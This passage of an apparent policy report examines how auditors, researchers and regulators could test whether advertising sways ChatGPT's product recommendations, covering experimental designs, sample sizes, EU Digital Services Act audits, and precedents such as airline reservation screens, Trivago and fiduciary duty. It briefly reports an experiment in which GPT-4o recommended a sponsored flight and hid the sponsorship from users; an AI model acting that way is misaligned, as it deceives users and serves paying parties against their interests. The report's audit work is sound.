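| Advertisers compared with non-advertisers | Anyone | Popular brands both advertise and get recommended |

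The internal test gives the best evidence because users are randomly assigned to a group that gets ads or one that doesn't. New reviews, Christmas sales and brand popularity therefore affect both groups equally. If the answers the two groups receive differ by more than chance can explain, advertising is the cause.

The group without ads needs an empty advertising database, as in the replays described earlier, rather than just hidden ads. If advertising data reached the model in both groups, it could bias both sets of answers, and the test would show no difference. The provider should also compare only the first answer in each conversation, since someone who has just seen an ad for a coffee grinder may ask about grinders next.

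Turning off all ads shows whether advertising as a whole changes the answers. To find out whether advertising helps the companies that pay, the provider can withdraw each advertiser's campaign from a random share of users, then compare how often the answers name that brand with and without the campaign. The lost advertising revenue would be tiny for a company with OpenAI's audience. Like a replay, neither test detects a preference that training has built into the model. The provider could also publish only the results it likes, so outsiders would need access to its records before relying on a finding of no influence.

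Outsiders can attempt something similar on ChatGPT, because OpenAI lets Free users turn ads off. An auditor could open several hundred Free accounts, turn off ads on a random half and put the same questions to all of them, avoiding questions that need the tools users lose when they turn off ads. An earlier tool called AdFisher ran randomised experiments on online advertising from the outside. If the answers differed between the groups, OpenAI would find it hard to attribute the difference to anything but the ad setting. Finding no difference would prove less, because turning ads off may remove only the ad boxes below the answers.

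### Before and after a campaign

An advertiser can compare an assistant's answers from before and after its campaign starts. Fileroom's *ChatGPT Ads Australia* used this design and is the closest thing to a direct public test of a live assistant. After several weeks of tracking how often AI answers named it, a marketing agency advertised its own services on ChatGPT for a month. Its visibility in ChatGPT's answers jumped in the week the ads began and roughly tripled within a fortnight. Its visibility on Gemini and Perplexity, where it did not advertise, showed no matching change, and rival agencies' visibility stayed flat.

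The rise is consistent with paid influence but is weak evidence for it. The test covers one brand and one start date, and the effect faded in the last weeks while the ads were still running. Fileroom declines to claim that the ads caused the rise, partly because of how tracking tools sample answers. For example, if a tool counted the ad as part of the response, measured visibility would jump on the day the campaign began even if the text above the ad stayed the same. Fileroom, which also sells visibility tracking, has paused the campaign to see whether its visibility falls. It plans to restart the campaign and publish the result either way.

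The use of other assistants as a control is the best part of the design. The estimated effect is

effect = (A₁ − A₀) − (B₁ − B₀)

where A is the brand's share of answers on the assistant that carries its ads, B is its share on another assistant, and 0 and 1 mean before and after the start. If a brand rises from 20% to 27% on ChatGPT and from 20% to 24% on Gemini, the estimate is 3 points, not 7. The subtraction removes the effect of a new product or a wider marketing campaign, which would probably show up on both assistants. It can't remove a change that affects only ChatGPT, such as a new model.

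Halliday (2026) reports in *How to Make Brand Content More Visible in AI Search* that citations in ChatGPT's answers about brands fell by 41% in the five weeks after ads launched, then mostly recovered. However, a major model update came at about the same time.

Seer Interactive's *ChatGPT changed their algorithm 46 days before announcing ads* reads far too much into a comparison of this kind. Brands' average visibility fell by 4.2 points in December and early January, and the marketing agency concluded that OpenAI was making free visibility scarce before it began to sell ads. The fall is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.009), but that doesn't show what caused it. The agency didn't compare ChatGPT with another assistant, and 44% of the brands lost no visibility.

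An advertiser willing to help an auditor could make the test much stronger by choosing at random which weeks to advertise. If it chose six weeks out of twelve, there would be 924 possible selections. If the ads had no effect, the chance that the six weeks with ads would also be the six when answers most favored the brand would be 1 in 924. The weeks may need gaps between them in case an ad's effect lingers. The advertiser would also have to collect the answers through test accounts, because advertisers receive only aggregated reports, not the conversations their ads appeared beside (SE Ranking, *How to advertise on ChatGPT*).

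### Comparing advertisers with other brands

Popular brands are more likely both to advertise and to be recommended, so the easiest comparison, between brands that advertise and brands that don't, is misleading.

Suppose a product category has 10 famous brands and 90 obscure ones. An assistant names each famous brand in 40% of its answers and each obscure one in 5%, and payment has no effect. Eight famous brands and 18 obscure ones advertise. On average, an advertiser appears in 15.8% of answers and any other brand in 5.9%. An auditor who saw only these averages might conclude that advertising nearly triples a brand's visibility.

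Models favour well-known brands even without payment, as Chu and Hou found with skincare. Results from Wang and colleagues suggest that the same preference could affect which ads win. If a language model scores ads for relevance and rates famous names higher, famous brands will appear more often both in the answers and in the ads below them.

An auditor can compare famous advertisers only with famous non-advertisers, or adjust for sales and reviews, much as Reuter and Zitzewitz did for mutual funds. This helps, but some causes are hard to measure, such as a well-organised website that attracts customers and is easy for a model to read. The comparison can also understate paid influence, because a company may buy ads when ChatGPT never mentions it. Seer Interactive's *Our Early View of ChatGPT Ads* (2026) recommends ads for this purpose.

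### How often advertisers appear in the answers above their ads

The largest set of figures on how often ChatGPT's answers mention the advertisers shown with them comes from Deda of SE Ranking, which sells search marketing software, including a tool for tracking ads in ChatGPT. On 23 July 2026 SE Ranking put 50,006 commercial prompts to ChatGPT and received an ad with 12,974 of the responses. The answer named the advertiser in 4.44% of these cases and cited its website in 3.63%. Only 12 answers cited the exact page that the ad linked to. Seer Interactive found similar rates in about two weeks of its own data, with 5.4% of advertisers named and 3.3% cited.

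Search Engine Land took the SE Ranking figures to mean that buying an ad doesn't seem to make a brand much more likely to appear in the answer. The data can't support this, because they don't show how often the same brands would have appeared without advertising. Advertising would have more than doubled their visibility if that rate were 2%, but would have had no effect if it were 4.44%.

The average advertiser's mention rate is only 4.44%, so payment can't have added more than 4.44 percentage points to it. That rules out a crude scheme in which every advertiser is mentioned in the text above its ad. Payment could still have had a large effect on a few brands, or led the assistant to describe advertisers more warmly or leave out their rivals.

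The makeup of the sample also pulls the average down. About one ad in seven was off topic, such as a clothing retailer's ad below an answer about dating apps. If none of those advertisers appeared in the answers, the rate for the remaining ads was about 5.2%. A single comparison site, BestMoney, accounted for at least 13.56% of the ads, and an answer to someone looking for a good insurer may name insurers rather than a site that compares them.

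In SE Ranking's data, answers in Google's AI Mode cited the advertiser's website 11.53% of the time, about three times as often as answers in ChatGPT. This doesn't show that Google's advertisers have more influence, because AI Mode had more than twice as many advertisers and usually showed two ads together, and its advertisers may be better known.

Because ChatGPT may show different ads when someone repeats a prompt, an auditor could ask the same question a hundred times and compare the answers above one brand's ad with the rest. This comparison could show a link between ads and answers even if the ads had no influence, because OpenAI's ad system can use the model's reply when it chooses an ad. An answer that praises a brand may therefore attract that brand's ad, or a rival's.

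### How much answers vary by themselves

An auditor can repeat the questions to measure how much answers change when nobody has changed anything. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues did this in September 2026, submitting each of their 117 questions three times under five conditions: the consumer interfaces of ChatGPT and Gemini, the programming interface (API) of each company, and AI Overviews in Google Search. Of the 1,755 attempts, 1,536 produced a response. Nearly all the rest were Google searches for which the researchers could not recover an AI Overview.

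Each request to a chatbot's website came from a fresh, logged-out browser session in the Netherlands. The researchers sent the same question to the API a fraction of a second after capturing the website's answer, so that changes on the web would not explain any difference between the two answers. Repeats of a question were usually about two hours apart.

The overlap between two answers was the number of products that both recommended divided by the number that either recommended. Two answers that each name ten products and have three in common have an overlap of 3/17, or about 0.18. The shares in the first two rows of the table cover answers that recommended at least one product or brand.

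| Measure | ChatGPT | Gemini | AI Overviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| States a preference in the first person | 79% | 7% | 2% |
| Calls a product the best | 73% | 43% | 48% |
| Product overlap between repeats | 0.178 | 0.287 | 0.421 |
| Overlap of cited sites between repeats | 26.0% | 29.8% | 45.9% |
| Overlap of cited sites between interface and API | 12.0% | 14.8% | Not tested |

When ChatGPT was asked the same question twice, the overlap between the products it recommended was 0.178, which was not significantly different from its overlap with Google's AI Overviews. Asking ChatGPT again therefore changed the recommendations about as much as switching to Google. The true overlaps are somewhat higher because the researchers did not merge different names for the same product.

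Much of the difference between ChatGPT's interface and its API is ordinary variation, since even repeats within the interface overlapped by only 26.0%. But the overlap between the interface and the API was less than half that, at 12.0%, and the mix of sites also differed. The API cited manufacturers such as Nvidia and Asus more often, while the interface cited more technology magazines. An auditor therefore can't use the API as an ad-free copy of ChatGPT, because the two would give different answers even without ads.

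The audit did not test whether ads change answers. It did not compare answers with and without payment, and the researchers used logged-out sessions, whereas OpenAI introduced its ads for logged-in users. A ranking audit could still use its questions, its collection method and its measure of how noisy the answers are.

### How many answers a test needs

Because answers vary so much, a small effect takes thousands of them to detect. For a test that compares the share of answers naming a brand in two groups, or arms, the number needed in each arm is

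n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the share without payment and p₂ the share with it. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. For a rise from 20% to 22%, the sum in square brackets is 0.3316 and the squared difference is 0.0004, so n is about 6,500.

| Share without payment | Share with payment | Answers per arm |
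|---|---|---|
| 20% | 21% | 25,600 |
| 20% | 22% | 6,500 |
| 20% | 25% | 1,100 |
| 40% | 45% | 1,500 |

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues collected 351 answers from ChatGPT's interface. With that many answers in each arm, a rise would have to be from 20% to about 29% for an auditor to have the same chance of detecting it.

Proving a breach of the example policy takes more answers because the policy tolerates a change of one percentage point. To show that a rise from 20% to 22% exceeds that tolerance, an auditor has to rule out a rise of one point or less, which takes about 26,000 answers per arm.

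All these numbers assume independent answers, but repeats of the same question tend to resemble each other. If ChatGPT nearly always recommends a certain brand for small kitchens, asking about small kitchens ten times adds little. When each arm has its own set of questions, the auditor has to multiply n by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of repeats per question and ρ measures how alike the repeats are, from 0 for independent to 1 for identical. Suppose ρ is 0.3. With five repeats the multiplier is 2.2, and the 6,500 answers become 14,300, spread over 2,860 questions. With 20 repeats it is 6.7, and the auditor needs about 43,600 answers to 2,180 questions. However many repeats the auditor adds, the number of questions can't fall below 1,950.

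Asking the same questions in both arms avoids most of this increase, because a question that always leads the assistant to mention a brand does so with or without ads. The auditor still needs a variety of questions, since payment may affect the answers to some much more than others.

Accounts cause a similar problem, and the auditor can't avoid it the same way if each account is in only one arm. Answers from one account may be alike because ChatGPT remembers earlier chats or because OpenAI is testing a new feature on that account. If each account supplies 50 answers and ρ is only 0.02, the multiplier is 1.98. The auditor then needs about 12,900 answers per arm, from roughly 260 accounts.

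Lurie and colleagues showed with simulated ChatGPT accounts that outsiders can work at this scale. But their prompts covered many subjects, and only questions about coffee help to test for influence by an espresso brand. An auditor can either concentrate on one product category or pool the results for many advertisers, though pooling could hide a strong effect for one of them.

Testing many brands separately produces false positives. Among 40 brands that payment has not helped, about two will appear to show an effect at the 5% level. Dividing the 5% threshold by 40 corrects for this but roughly doubles the sample needed, to about 13,700 answers per arm to detect a rise from 20% to 22%.

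The analysis also has to account for how the auditor collected the answers. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues estimated their margins of error by repeatedly drawing whole questions at random, with all their repeats, and recalculating the result each time. Drawing single answers would have treated the repeats as independent and made the results look more certain than they were. When the auditor has assigned accounts to the arms, the same method works by drawing whole accounts.

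A provider may have broken its promise even if a test finds no statistically significant effect. Suppose an auditor collects 6,500 independent answers per arm, and the brand appears in 20.0% of answers without ads and 20.2% with them. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 1.2 percentage points to a rise of 1.6, so the provider might still have broken a promise to keep the change within one point.

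### Publishing enough for others to check

To check an audit, others need more than a written description of its method. When Maier and colleagues rebuilt the sponsored-flight experiment from its description, three omitted details each moved a result by tens of percentage points, according to *Just Ask for a Table*. In one case, they set the judge model's output limit too low. The model used up the limit on reasoning before reaching a verdict, so the measured rate of sponsored recommendations was 4.7% instead of about 65%.

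In another case, the judge could read the model's private reasoning, which contained the word "sponsoring". The judge wrongly counted this as disclosure to the user, so the measured concealment rate was 3% instead of about 96%. An auditor that made the same error could clear a provider that had broken its promise.

The assistant may also change before anyone repeats the audit. GPT-4o recommended the sponsored flight about 71% of the time in the original experiment and 45% in the replication, probably because OpenAI had updated the model under the same name. The auditor should therefore publish the date and full text of each answer, the label the judge gave it, and the code.

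An auditor who publishes the test questions beforehand lets the provider prepare for them, but one who keeps them secret could drop any that gave unwanted results. The auditor can avoid both problems by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of the list before the test and the questions themselves afterwards. Anyone can then check that the questions match the fingerprint.

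## Giving outside auditors and regulators access

A ranking audit can show that payment changed ChatGPT's answers, but usually not how. Several clauses of the example policy also cover prompts, logs and training records that outsiders never receive. Those clauses are credible only if the provider lets someone inspect its records, or if a regulator or court can demand them.

### Who can see what

| Who checks | What they see | A breach they could find | What they would miss |
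|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Their own answers, one at a time | A sponsored link where the provider promised none | A rise in how often a brand appears |
| Outside researchers | Thousands of answers from test accounts | A brand that appears more often whenever its ads are running | The cause, and any bias that training built in earlier |
| Appointed auditors | Logs, code, prompts, and training and release records | A system prompt that names an advertiser to favour | Anything outside their contract or missing from the records |
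| Regulators and courts | The same records, plus emails and sworn testimony | A decision that managers hid from the auditors | Breaches that give no one a reason to investigate |

An auditor who checks only one answer can miss many of the sites an assistant cites for the same question. When Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues asked ChatGPT the same question three times, it had cited an average of 2.65 different sites after the first answer and 5.56 after the third.

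Researchers can repeat questions as often as they can afford to, but they rarely see which pages the model retrieved but didn't cite. In the same audit, web searches through ChatGPT's programming interface returned about 37 pages per question, and the answer cited about three. An auditor with the logs from the consumer interface could check whether retrieved pages were more likely to be cited if they belonged to advertisers.

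Auditors depend on the records a company keeps and on the questions it hires them to answer. A court can make a company disclose more, as happened with Google's internal emails about search revenue, but only after somebody brings a case.

### Airline reservation screens

In 1976 American Airlines and United Airlines began installing their reservation systems, Sabre and Apollo, in travel agencies. The systems also listed rival airlines' flights. A 1982 study by American found that travel agents chose the flight on the first line more than half the time, and one on the first screen 92% of the time.

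American Airlines used its reservation system, Sabre, to favour its own flights, at first by adjusting the weight given to factors such as journey time. When New York Air started flying between New York and Detroit in late 1981, its flights soon fell to the bottom of Sabre's screen. It lost most of its bookings and dropped all eight of its daily flights on the route. Robert Crandall, American's president, defended the practice to Congress in 1983, arguing that the airline had built the system to gain this advantage.

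In 1984, the US Civil Aeronautics Board banned computer reservation systems from using an airline's identity to rank flights and required them to charge airlines equal fees. Travel agencies and listed airlines could ask for the ranking criteria, the weight of each one and the specifications programmers had used to write the algorithm. A rival airline that suspected bias could therefore compare the stated formula with the order of flights on the screen.

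The rules ended the open favouritism, but airlines found other ways to move up the rankings. Systems often ranked single-airline connections above two-airline ones, so partners sold each other's flights under a shared code to make two airlines look like one. The same flight could also appear under several codes, pushing competitors down the screen. A provider that published ChatGPT's ranking factors could expect sellers to respond similarly.

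The US Department of Transportation let most of the rules expire in January 2004 and the ban on display bias that July. By then, American airlines had sold their stakes in the systems, and travellers could compare fares online. In 2016 the department adopted a weaker rule that allows bias in online flight displays if the company discloses it.

The European Community adopted its own code in 1989. An amendment in 1993 required each system to keep its shared display separate from any airline's private systems in a "clear and verifiable manner". An independent auditor had access to the programs at all times and reported to the European Commission at least once a year. The system's owner proposed the auditor, but if any listed airline objected that the auditor wasn't capable of the job, the Commission decided. A 2009 regulation kept the ban on biased displays but replaced the yearly technical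 audit with an audited report on ownership and governance every four years.

### Trivago in an Australian court

Trivago's television advertisements in Australia presented its website as a way to find the best price for a hotel room. For each hotel, the site displayed one booking site's offer much more prominently than the rest. Booking sites paid Trivago for each click, and the amount they paid affected which offer Trivago displayed most prominently.

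The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) sued Trivago in August 2018. Computer scientists for both sides examined the ranking algorithm and testified about the factors that influenced its rankings. In January 2020, the Federal Court found that Trivago had misled consumers and that the payment it received per click had carried significant weight in the rankings. Trivago's data showed that a more expensive offer had taken the top position over a cheaper one in 66.8% of listings.

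A Trivago user who opened the full list of offers could have found the cheaper room, but not why the site ordered the offers as it did. The standard for judging that order was also unusually clear, because the offers were for the same hotel and Trivago had promised a good price. An expert who examined ChatGPT's choice between two different espresso machines would find it harder to say which should have come first.

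Trivago lost an appeal in November 2020, and in April 2022 the court ordered it to pay A$44.7 million. The ACCC had asked for at least A$90 million. Trivago had received about A$58 million from clicks on offers that weren't the cheapest, and consumers had overpaid about A$38 million for those rooms. Some users would have clicked on a more expensive offer anyway, so Trivago gained less than A$58 million from misleading people, but the penalty alone may not have exceeded that gain. More than five years passed between the start of the conduct and the penalty.

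### Ofgem's Confidence Code

Ofgem, Britain's energy regulator, has run the voluntary Confidence Code for price-comparison sites since 2013. Accredited sites had to be independent of energy suppliers, compare tariffs from the whole market and undergo regular audits.

In October 2014 The Big Deal, a company that organised group switching, accused the five biggest comparison sites of hiding tariffs that paid them no commission. The sites asked visitors whether they wanted to see deals they could switch to straight away, and some sites had preselected "yes". With "yes" selected, the results left out suppliers that had no agreement with the site, including some of the cheapest. The sites replied that visitors could still choose the full list, and that a site couldn't arrange a switch to a supplier it had no agreement with.

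A committee of MPs criticised the energy comparison sites in February 2015. Ofgem tightened the code from the end of March, barring sites from preselecting the shorter list and requiring them to name the suppliers that paid them commission. Audits had not prevented the dispute, and accredited sites such as uSwitch and MoneySuperMarket were among those accused. An auditor can confirm that a site has a full list without checking how many users reach it.

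The Competition and Markets Authority argued in 2016 that the whole-market rule gave sites less reason to negotiate special deals, because suppliers could appear on a site without paying. Ofgem later let sites show the shorter list first again if they explained this clearly and still offered the full list. For an assistant that recommends only sellers it has agreements with, the equivalent would be to state clearly which sellers it has left out.

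### What the Digital Services Act requires of ChatGPT

The European Union's Digital Services Act places extra duties on search engines and platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, based on the 159.1 million monthly users OpenAI had declared. Ads had just reached ChatGPT users in 31 European countries, according to the law firm Slaughter and May (2026).

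Under the European Commission's announcement, *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has four months to comply, "i.e. by January 2027". Some news reports, including one by PPC Land, put the deadline at the end of December. Either way, the extra duties do not yet apply in early December 2026.

OpenAI will have to assess the "systemic risks" that ChatGPT creates, reduce them and pay for an independent audit every year. It must also set up a compliance function separate from its other operations, as Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* explains. The first 19 services under the EU's Digital Services Act took on these duties in August 2023 and published their audits in November 2024. On the same timetable, OpenAI would publish ChatGPT's first audit around spring 2028.

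| Duty | How it could help to test OpenAI's promise | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | OpenAI has to account for its advertising system in writing | OpenAI makes the first judgment of how serious a risk is |
| Independent audit | The auditor can demand data about the algorithms | The auditor checks duties under the Act, not OpenAI's own policy |
| Public ad repository | Anyone can look up who advertised, when and to whom | The price of each ad, the user's question and the answer above the ad |
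| Researcher access | Approved researchers can request internal data | The research has to concern systemic risks in the EU |

### Whether these duties reach the link between ads and answers

The Act doesn't prohibit advertising from influencing organic answers. Its closest provision requires a risk assessment that covers threats to fundamental rights, including consumer protection. The assessment must also consider how the company's systems for choosing ads contribute to the risks. Systematic bias towards advertisers across 159 million users could reasonably count as such a risk, but OpenAI could also report that it had considered the possibility and found it unlikely.

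The designation may not cover every answer. The Act defines a search engine as a service that can search, in principle, all websites, but many ChatGPT conversations involve no web search. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service". Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) write in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the Commission does not appear to have separated the service's functions. They argue that the chat function could count as a "related system", which would bring it into the risk assessment. Otherwise, OpenAI could leave out advice that the model gives without searching the web.

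There is also a dispute over whether the Act's rules for individual ads apply to ChatGPT. PPC Land lists a duty to identify who paid for each ad and a ban on profiling minors among the rules that now matter for ChatGPT. Both are written for online platforms, which the Act treats separately from search engines. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argue in *Between search and platform* that ChatGPT is a hybrid of the two. If the Commission or a court agreed, those rules would also apply.

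The repository could also help researchers test whether ads influence the assistant's answers. OpenAI must publish each ad with the advertiser, the dates, the targeting criteria and the number of people it reached, and keep the entry for a year after the ad last ran. Researchers who want to compare a brand's share of answers before and after a campaign currently need the advertiser to tell them the dates. From 2027 they could look up the dates for hundreds of brands and track the answers themselves. They would still need a control, such as the same brand's share on Gemini.

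Internal data would allow a stronger test. A vetted researcher could ask how often answers named a brand to users who were eligible for its ads and to similar users who weren't. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using this route to study whether Google's AI Overviews take readers away from news sites. But access can be slow, and companies can raise concerns about trade secrets. Applicants withdrew six of the eight applications that Germany's regulator had received by the end of 2025, according to PPC Land.

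OpenAI could close part of the gap itself. Auditors under the Act also check any commitments a company has made through a recognised code of conduct, and the Act provides for such codes on online advertising. If assistant providers used such a code to commit to keeping their answers independent, the yearly audit would have to cover that commitment.

### What the published audits have found

KPMG, which audits some of the services itself, counted negative overall results for 18 of the 19 services in the first round and 19 of the 23 in the second. A service gets a negative overall result if it fails even one duty, and most opinions on individual duties were positive. The share of positive opinions rose from 72% to 79% between the two rounds, and the share of negative ones fell from 11% to 6%. Common problems included unclear terms and conditions and faulty systems for reporting illegal content.

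These audits were much weaker on algorithms. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) quotes the accountancy firm EY, which said in its YouTube report that it gave no opinion on the "design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements in reports on other services. The Act gives auditors access to all relevant data, so they could have looked more closely.

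EY's audit of Facebook left out 14 provisions, including those on systemic risk, because the Commission was already investigating Facebook's compliance with them. EY had also agreed with Meta not to give opinions on what the law means. It tested several duties against Meta's own definitions, such as 72 hours for "timely" handling of a complaint. If an auditor took the same approach to ChatGPT, OpenAI would decide what "influence" means.

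*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík et al., 2026) compared the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. One rule it examined bans platforms from targeting ads by profiling people's health, politics or other sensitive characteristics. YouTube's auditors checked that advertisers couldn't select such categories, and TikTok's checked that the system blocked forbidden keywords. Meta's auditors noted that the advertiser was contractually responsible for the data. None of these checks would catch a system that infers an illness from someone's behaviour and chooses ads accordingly. Similarly, an auditor could confirm that OpenAI runs ads and answers on separate services but never compare answers with and without ads.

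Solarova and colleagues also found that auditors' candour seemed to count against a company. TikTok's auditors admitted that they couldn't verify its recommendation controls for the whole period, and TikTok received a negative conclusion. YouTube's auditors wrote that they had checked its sorting of adults and minors "with reasonable accuracy" but gave no method or error rate, and YouTube passed. The confidential versions may contain more detail, but the public can't see that evidence and so can't rely on it.

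Solarova and colleagues propose testing platforms with simulated users, as Lurie and colleagues did with ChatGPT. An appointed auditor could add a comparison that Lurie and colleagues lacked by running the same questions inside the company with the advertising database empty.

Zornetta (2026) examined all 19 first-round reports and likewise found significant problems in how auditors verified platforms' disclosures. A third round came out in late 2026. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes the documents as legalistic, long and often hard to understand. Scott and Jahangir's outlet has built a searchable library of them.

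### Auditors whom the company chooses and pays

Companies under the Act hire their own auditors. EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 audits, and Tech Policy Press notes that many of the firms already had relationships with the platforms. To limit conflicts of interest, the Act prohibits auditors from taking fees that depend on the result or working for the same company for more than ten years in a row. They also may not have sold the company other services related to the audit in the previous year. These rules don't stop a company from replacing an auditor it dislikes.

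X replaced its first Digital Services Act (DSA) auditor, FTI Consulting, as Albert (2025) recounts in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* FTI was the only auditor to give negative opinions on systemic risk, even though the European Commission was investigating X at the time. It found, among other failings, that X had not properly assessed how its advertising and recommendation systems contributed to risks. X declined to act on these findings and hired BDO for the next round. BDO followed guidance from an accountancy industry group and gave no conclusion on duties under investigation.

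X may have had other reasons for changing auditors, and only one other service, AliExpress, did so between the two rounds. The many negative results also show that auditors will criticise the companies that pay them, at least about paperwork and procedures. They have been more cautious about broad questions of risk, which would probably include whether ads affect an assistant's answers.

An experiment in India suggests that the way auditors are paid affects how honestly they report. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) worked with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, where factories had chosen and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a random group of factories, the regulator assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had some of their measurements repeated. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory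 met the standard, and the factories reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each change contributed. Measuring a factory's pollution is also simpler than measuring commercial influence on an AI assistant's answers.

OpenAI could adopt a similar arrangement without a new law. It could pay into a fund from which a consumer organisation or regulator hires the auditor, and give up the right to dismiss that auditor early. It could also let merchants object to the choice of auditor, as airlines could under the European code.

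### The fine on X and what followed

On 5 December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million in its first decision that a company had broken the Digital Services Act. According to Pingen (2026), in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, X's paid blue checkmark deceived users, and its ad repository was too opaque and unreliable for researchers to examine. The Commission also found that X had obstructed researchers' access to public data. X had 90 working days to fix the repository and the access problems, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*.

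Two of the three breaches concerned tools that outsiders would need to test ChatGPT, so OpenAI has some reason to build them properly. But the Commission's case, opened in December 2023, took two years, and a company can gain a lot from a breach in that time.

Later fines have been larger, with PPC Land reporting €200 million for Temu in May 2026 and €550 million for AliExpress in July. The Temu case is more relevant to ChatGPT because the Commission fined the company for failing to assess the risks from illegal products on its marketplace. OpenAI could likewise be fined for a careless assessment of how ads affect answers, even if nobody had proved that they do. The Act allows fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. A company with a hypothetical turnover of $30 billion could therefore be fined up to $1.8 billion, enough to deter it from seeking a $50 million gain if the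 chance of detection and punishment were about 3%.

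## Accepting a legal duty of loyalty to the user

The European Commission can fine OpenAI for a careless risk assessment, but no rule described so far obliges OpenAI to give advice that serves the person who asked for it. A duty of loyalty would, because it is a legal duty to act in another person's interest and not to let one's own interest conflict with it. A person or firm that owes someone both this duty and a duty of care is a fiduciary, as lawyers are to their clients. Legislators could impose a duty of loyalty on AI providers, courts could find that it already exists, or a provider could accept it by contract.

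### From honest selling to fiduciary duty

American law sets duties of different strength for people who give financial advice. To compare them, suppose an assistant can recommend either of two equally good espresso machines. One costs $250 and pays the provider a 2% commission, or $5. The other costs $290 and pays 12%, or $34.80.

| Duty | What the adviser must do | Could the assistant recommend the $290 machine? |
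|---|---|---|
| No deception | Avoid false or misleading statements | Yes, if the provider doesn't pretend to be unpaid |
| Suitability | Have good reason to think the product fits the customer | Yes, because it makes good coffee and the user can afford it |
| Best interest | Not put its own income ahead of the customer's interest when making a recommendation | Only for a reason that benefits the user |
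| Fiduciary | Serve the client throughout the relationship, and remove conflicts or get informed consent to them | Only for such a reason, and only if the user has knowingly accepted the commission |

The fiduciary standard for investment advisers comes from a 1940 law, as the Supreme Court interpreted it in SEC v. Capital Gains Research Bureau (1963). Capital Gains sold a newsletter to about 5,000 subscribers. It bought shares, recommended them to its readers as long-term investments, and sold its own holding when the price rose. The Court ruled that the SEC could force the firm to disclose this trading without showing that it meant to harm its readers or that any of them had lost money, because Congress had wanted to expose any conflict that might sway an adviser "consciously or unconsciously". That reasoning suits AI providers, whose answers can favour advertisers without anyone intending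 it. In 1985 the Court excluded newsletters that give every reader the same advice from the law, but an assistant that tailors its advice to one user's savings would be harder to exclude.

Brokers, who earn commissions by selling investments, long had to meet only the suitability standard. Since June 2020, the SEC's Regulation Best Interest has held them to the third standard in the table. It also bans sales contests and bonuses for selling particular securities within a limited period, incentives similar to the volume target in the CFPB's lender example. But customers can't sue under it, and a broker's duty usually ends once the customer has the recommendation.

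The Labor Department, which oversees workplace pensions, has tried twice to extend fiduciary duty to more of these sellers. Its 1975 test covers only people who give advice regularly, so someone who makes a single recommendation to move a pension into a private account might not be covered. The department proposed a broader rule in April 2015 and finalised it a year later. The rule would have required firms taking commissions on private retirement accounts to sign a contract promising to act in the customer's best interest, and they could not have made customers give up the right to bring class actions. A federal appeals court struck down the rule in 2018, before firms had to sign those contracts.

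The department's second attempt, in 2024, also failed. Insurance industry groups brought two lawsuits, in which federal courts in Texas suspended the rule and then struck it down, according to the US Department of Labor's *Retirement Security Rule* page. In March 2026 the US Department of Labor (2026) restored the old test and announced that it had no current plans for another rule. Regulation Best Interest and the states' own best-interest standards remain in force, according to InvestmentNews' *Texas court tosses Biden-era DOL fiduciary rule, handing win to industry groups* (2026).

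### Whether these duties changed advice

In *The Market for Financial Advice*, Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012) sent trained auditors to financial advisers to pose as customers with different portfolios. Some portfolios contained mistakes that advisers could profit from, such as chasing funds with high recent returns. Another was a sound, diversified mix of low-fee index funds. In nearly 300 visits, advisers recommended actively managed funds about half the time and index funds less than a tenth of the time. They often encouraged the profitable mistakes and tried to move even customers with the sound portfolio into more expensive funds.

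The audit shows how advisers behaved when their income depended on what customers bought, but it did not test what a stricter duty would have changed. The advisers also all worked in the Boston area (Washington Monthly, *think twice about that financial advisor*, 2012). Schoar has also pointed out that honest advisers may struggle to compete if their rivals can attract poorly informed customers with exaggerated claims. An AI provider that accepted a duty of loyalty when its rivals did not could have the same problem.

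Better evidence on the duty itself comes from variable annuities, insurance products that invest a customer's savings and can later pay a retirement income. Insurers typically pay brokers more for selling the expensive ones. *Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty* (Egan, Ge and Tang, 2022) found that sales were four times as sensitive to brokers' interests as to investors'. It also found that sales of high-expense annuities fell by 52% after the Labor Department proposed its first rule. Sales of all variable annuities fell by 19%, from $32 billion in the first quarter of 2015 to $26 billion a year later, according to InvestmentNews' *Obama-era fiduciary rule cut sales of expensive annuities*.

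Those quarters came before the final rule, so the industry changed its behaviour merely because it expected a duty. Falling share prices may have reduced annuity sales in early 2016, but they don't easily explain why sales of expensive annuities fell so much more than sales of the rest. The sales figures don't show what people who avoided an expensive annuity did with their money instead.

*Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice* (Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi, 2025) compared annuity sales by brokers on either side of state borders. Courts in some states hold brokers to a fiduciary duty and courts in others don't. Registered investment advisers owe the duty in every state, so the paper used them as a control. It found that the duty raised customers' risk-adjusted returns by about 0.25 percentage points a year at the affected firms, or $25 on $10,000.

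A duty could raise the average quality of advice by making business more expensive for every firm, so that some leave the market, or by making bad advice in particular more costly to give. Bhattacharya and colleagues found evidence of both effects. In their simulations, advice kept improving as the duty became stricter. However, the simulations included duties stricter than any the states had imposed, and the data cover only one kind of product.

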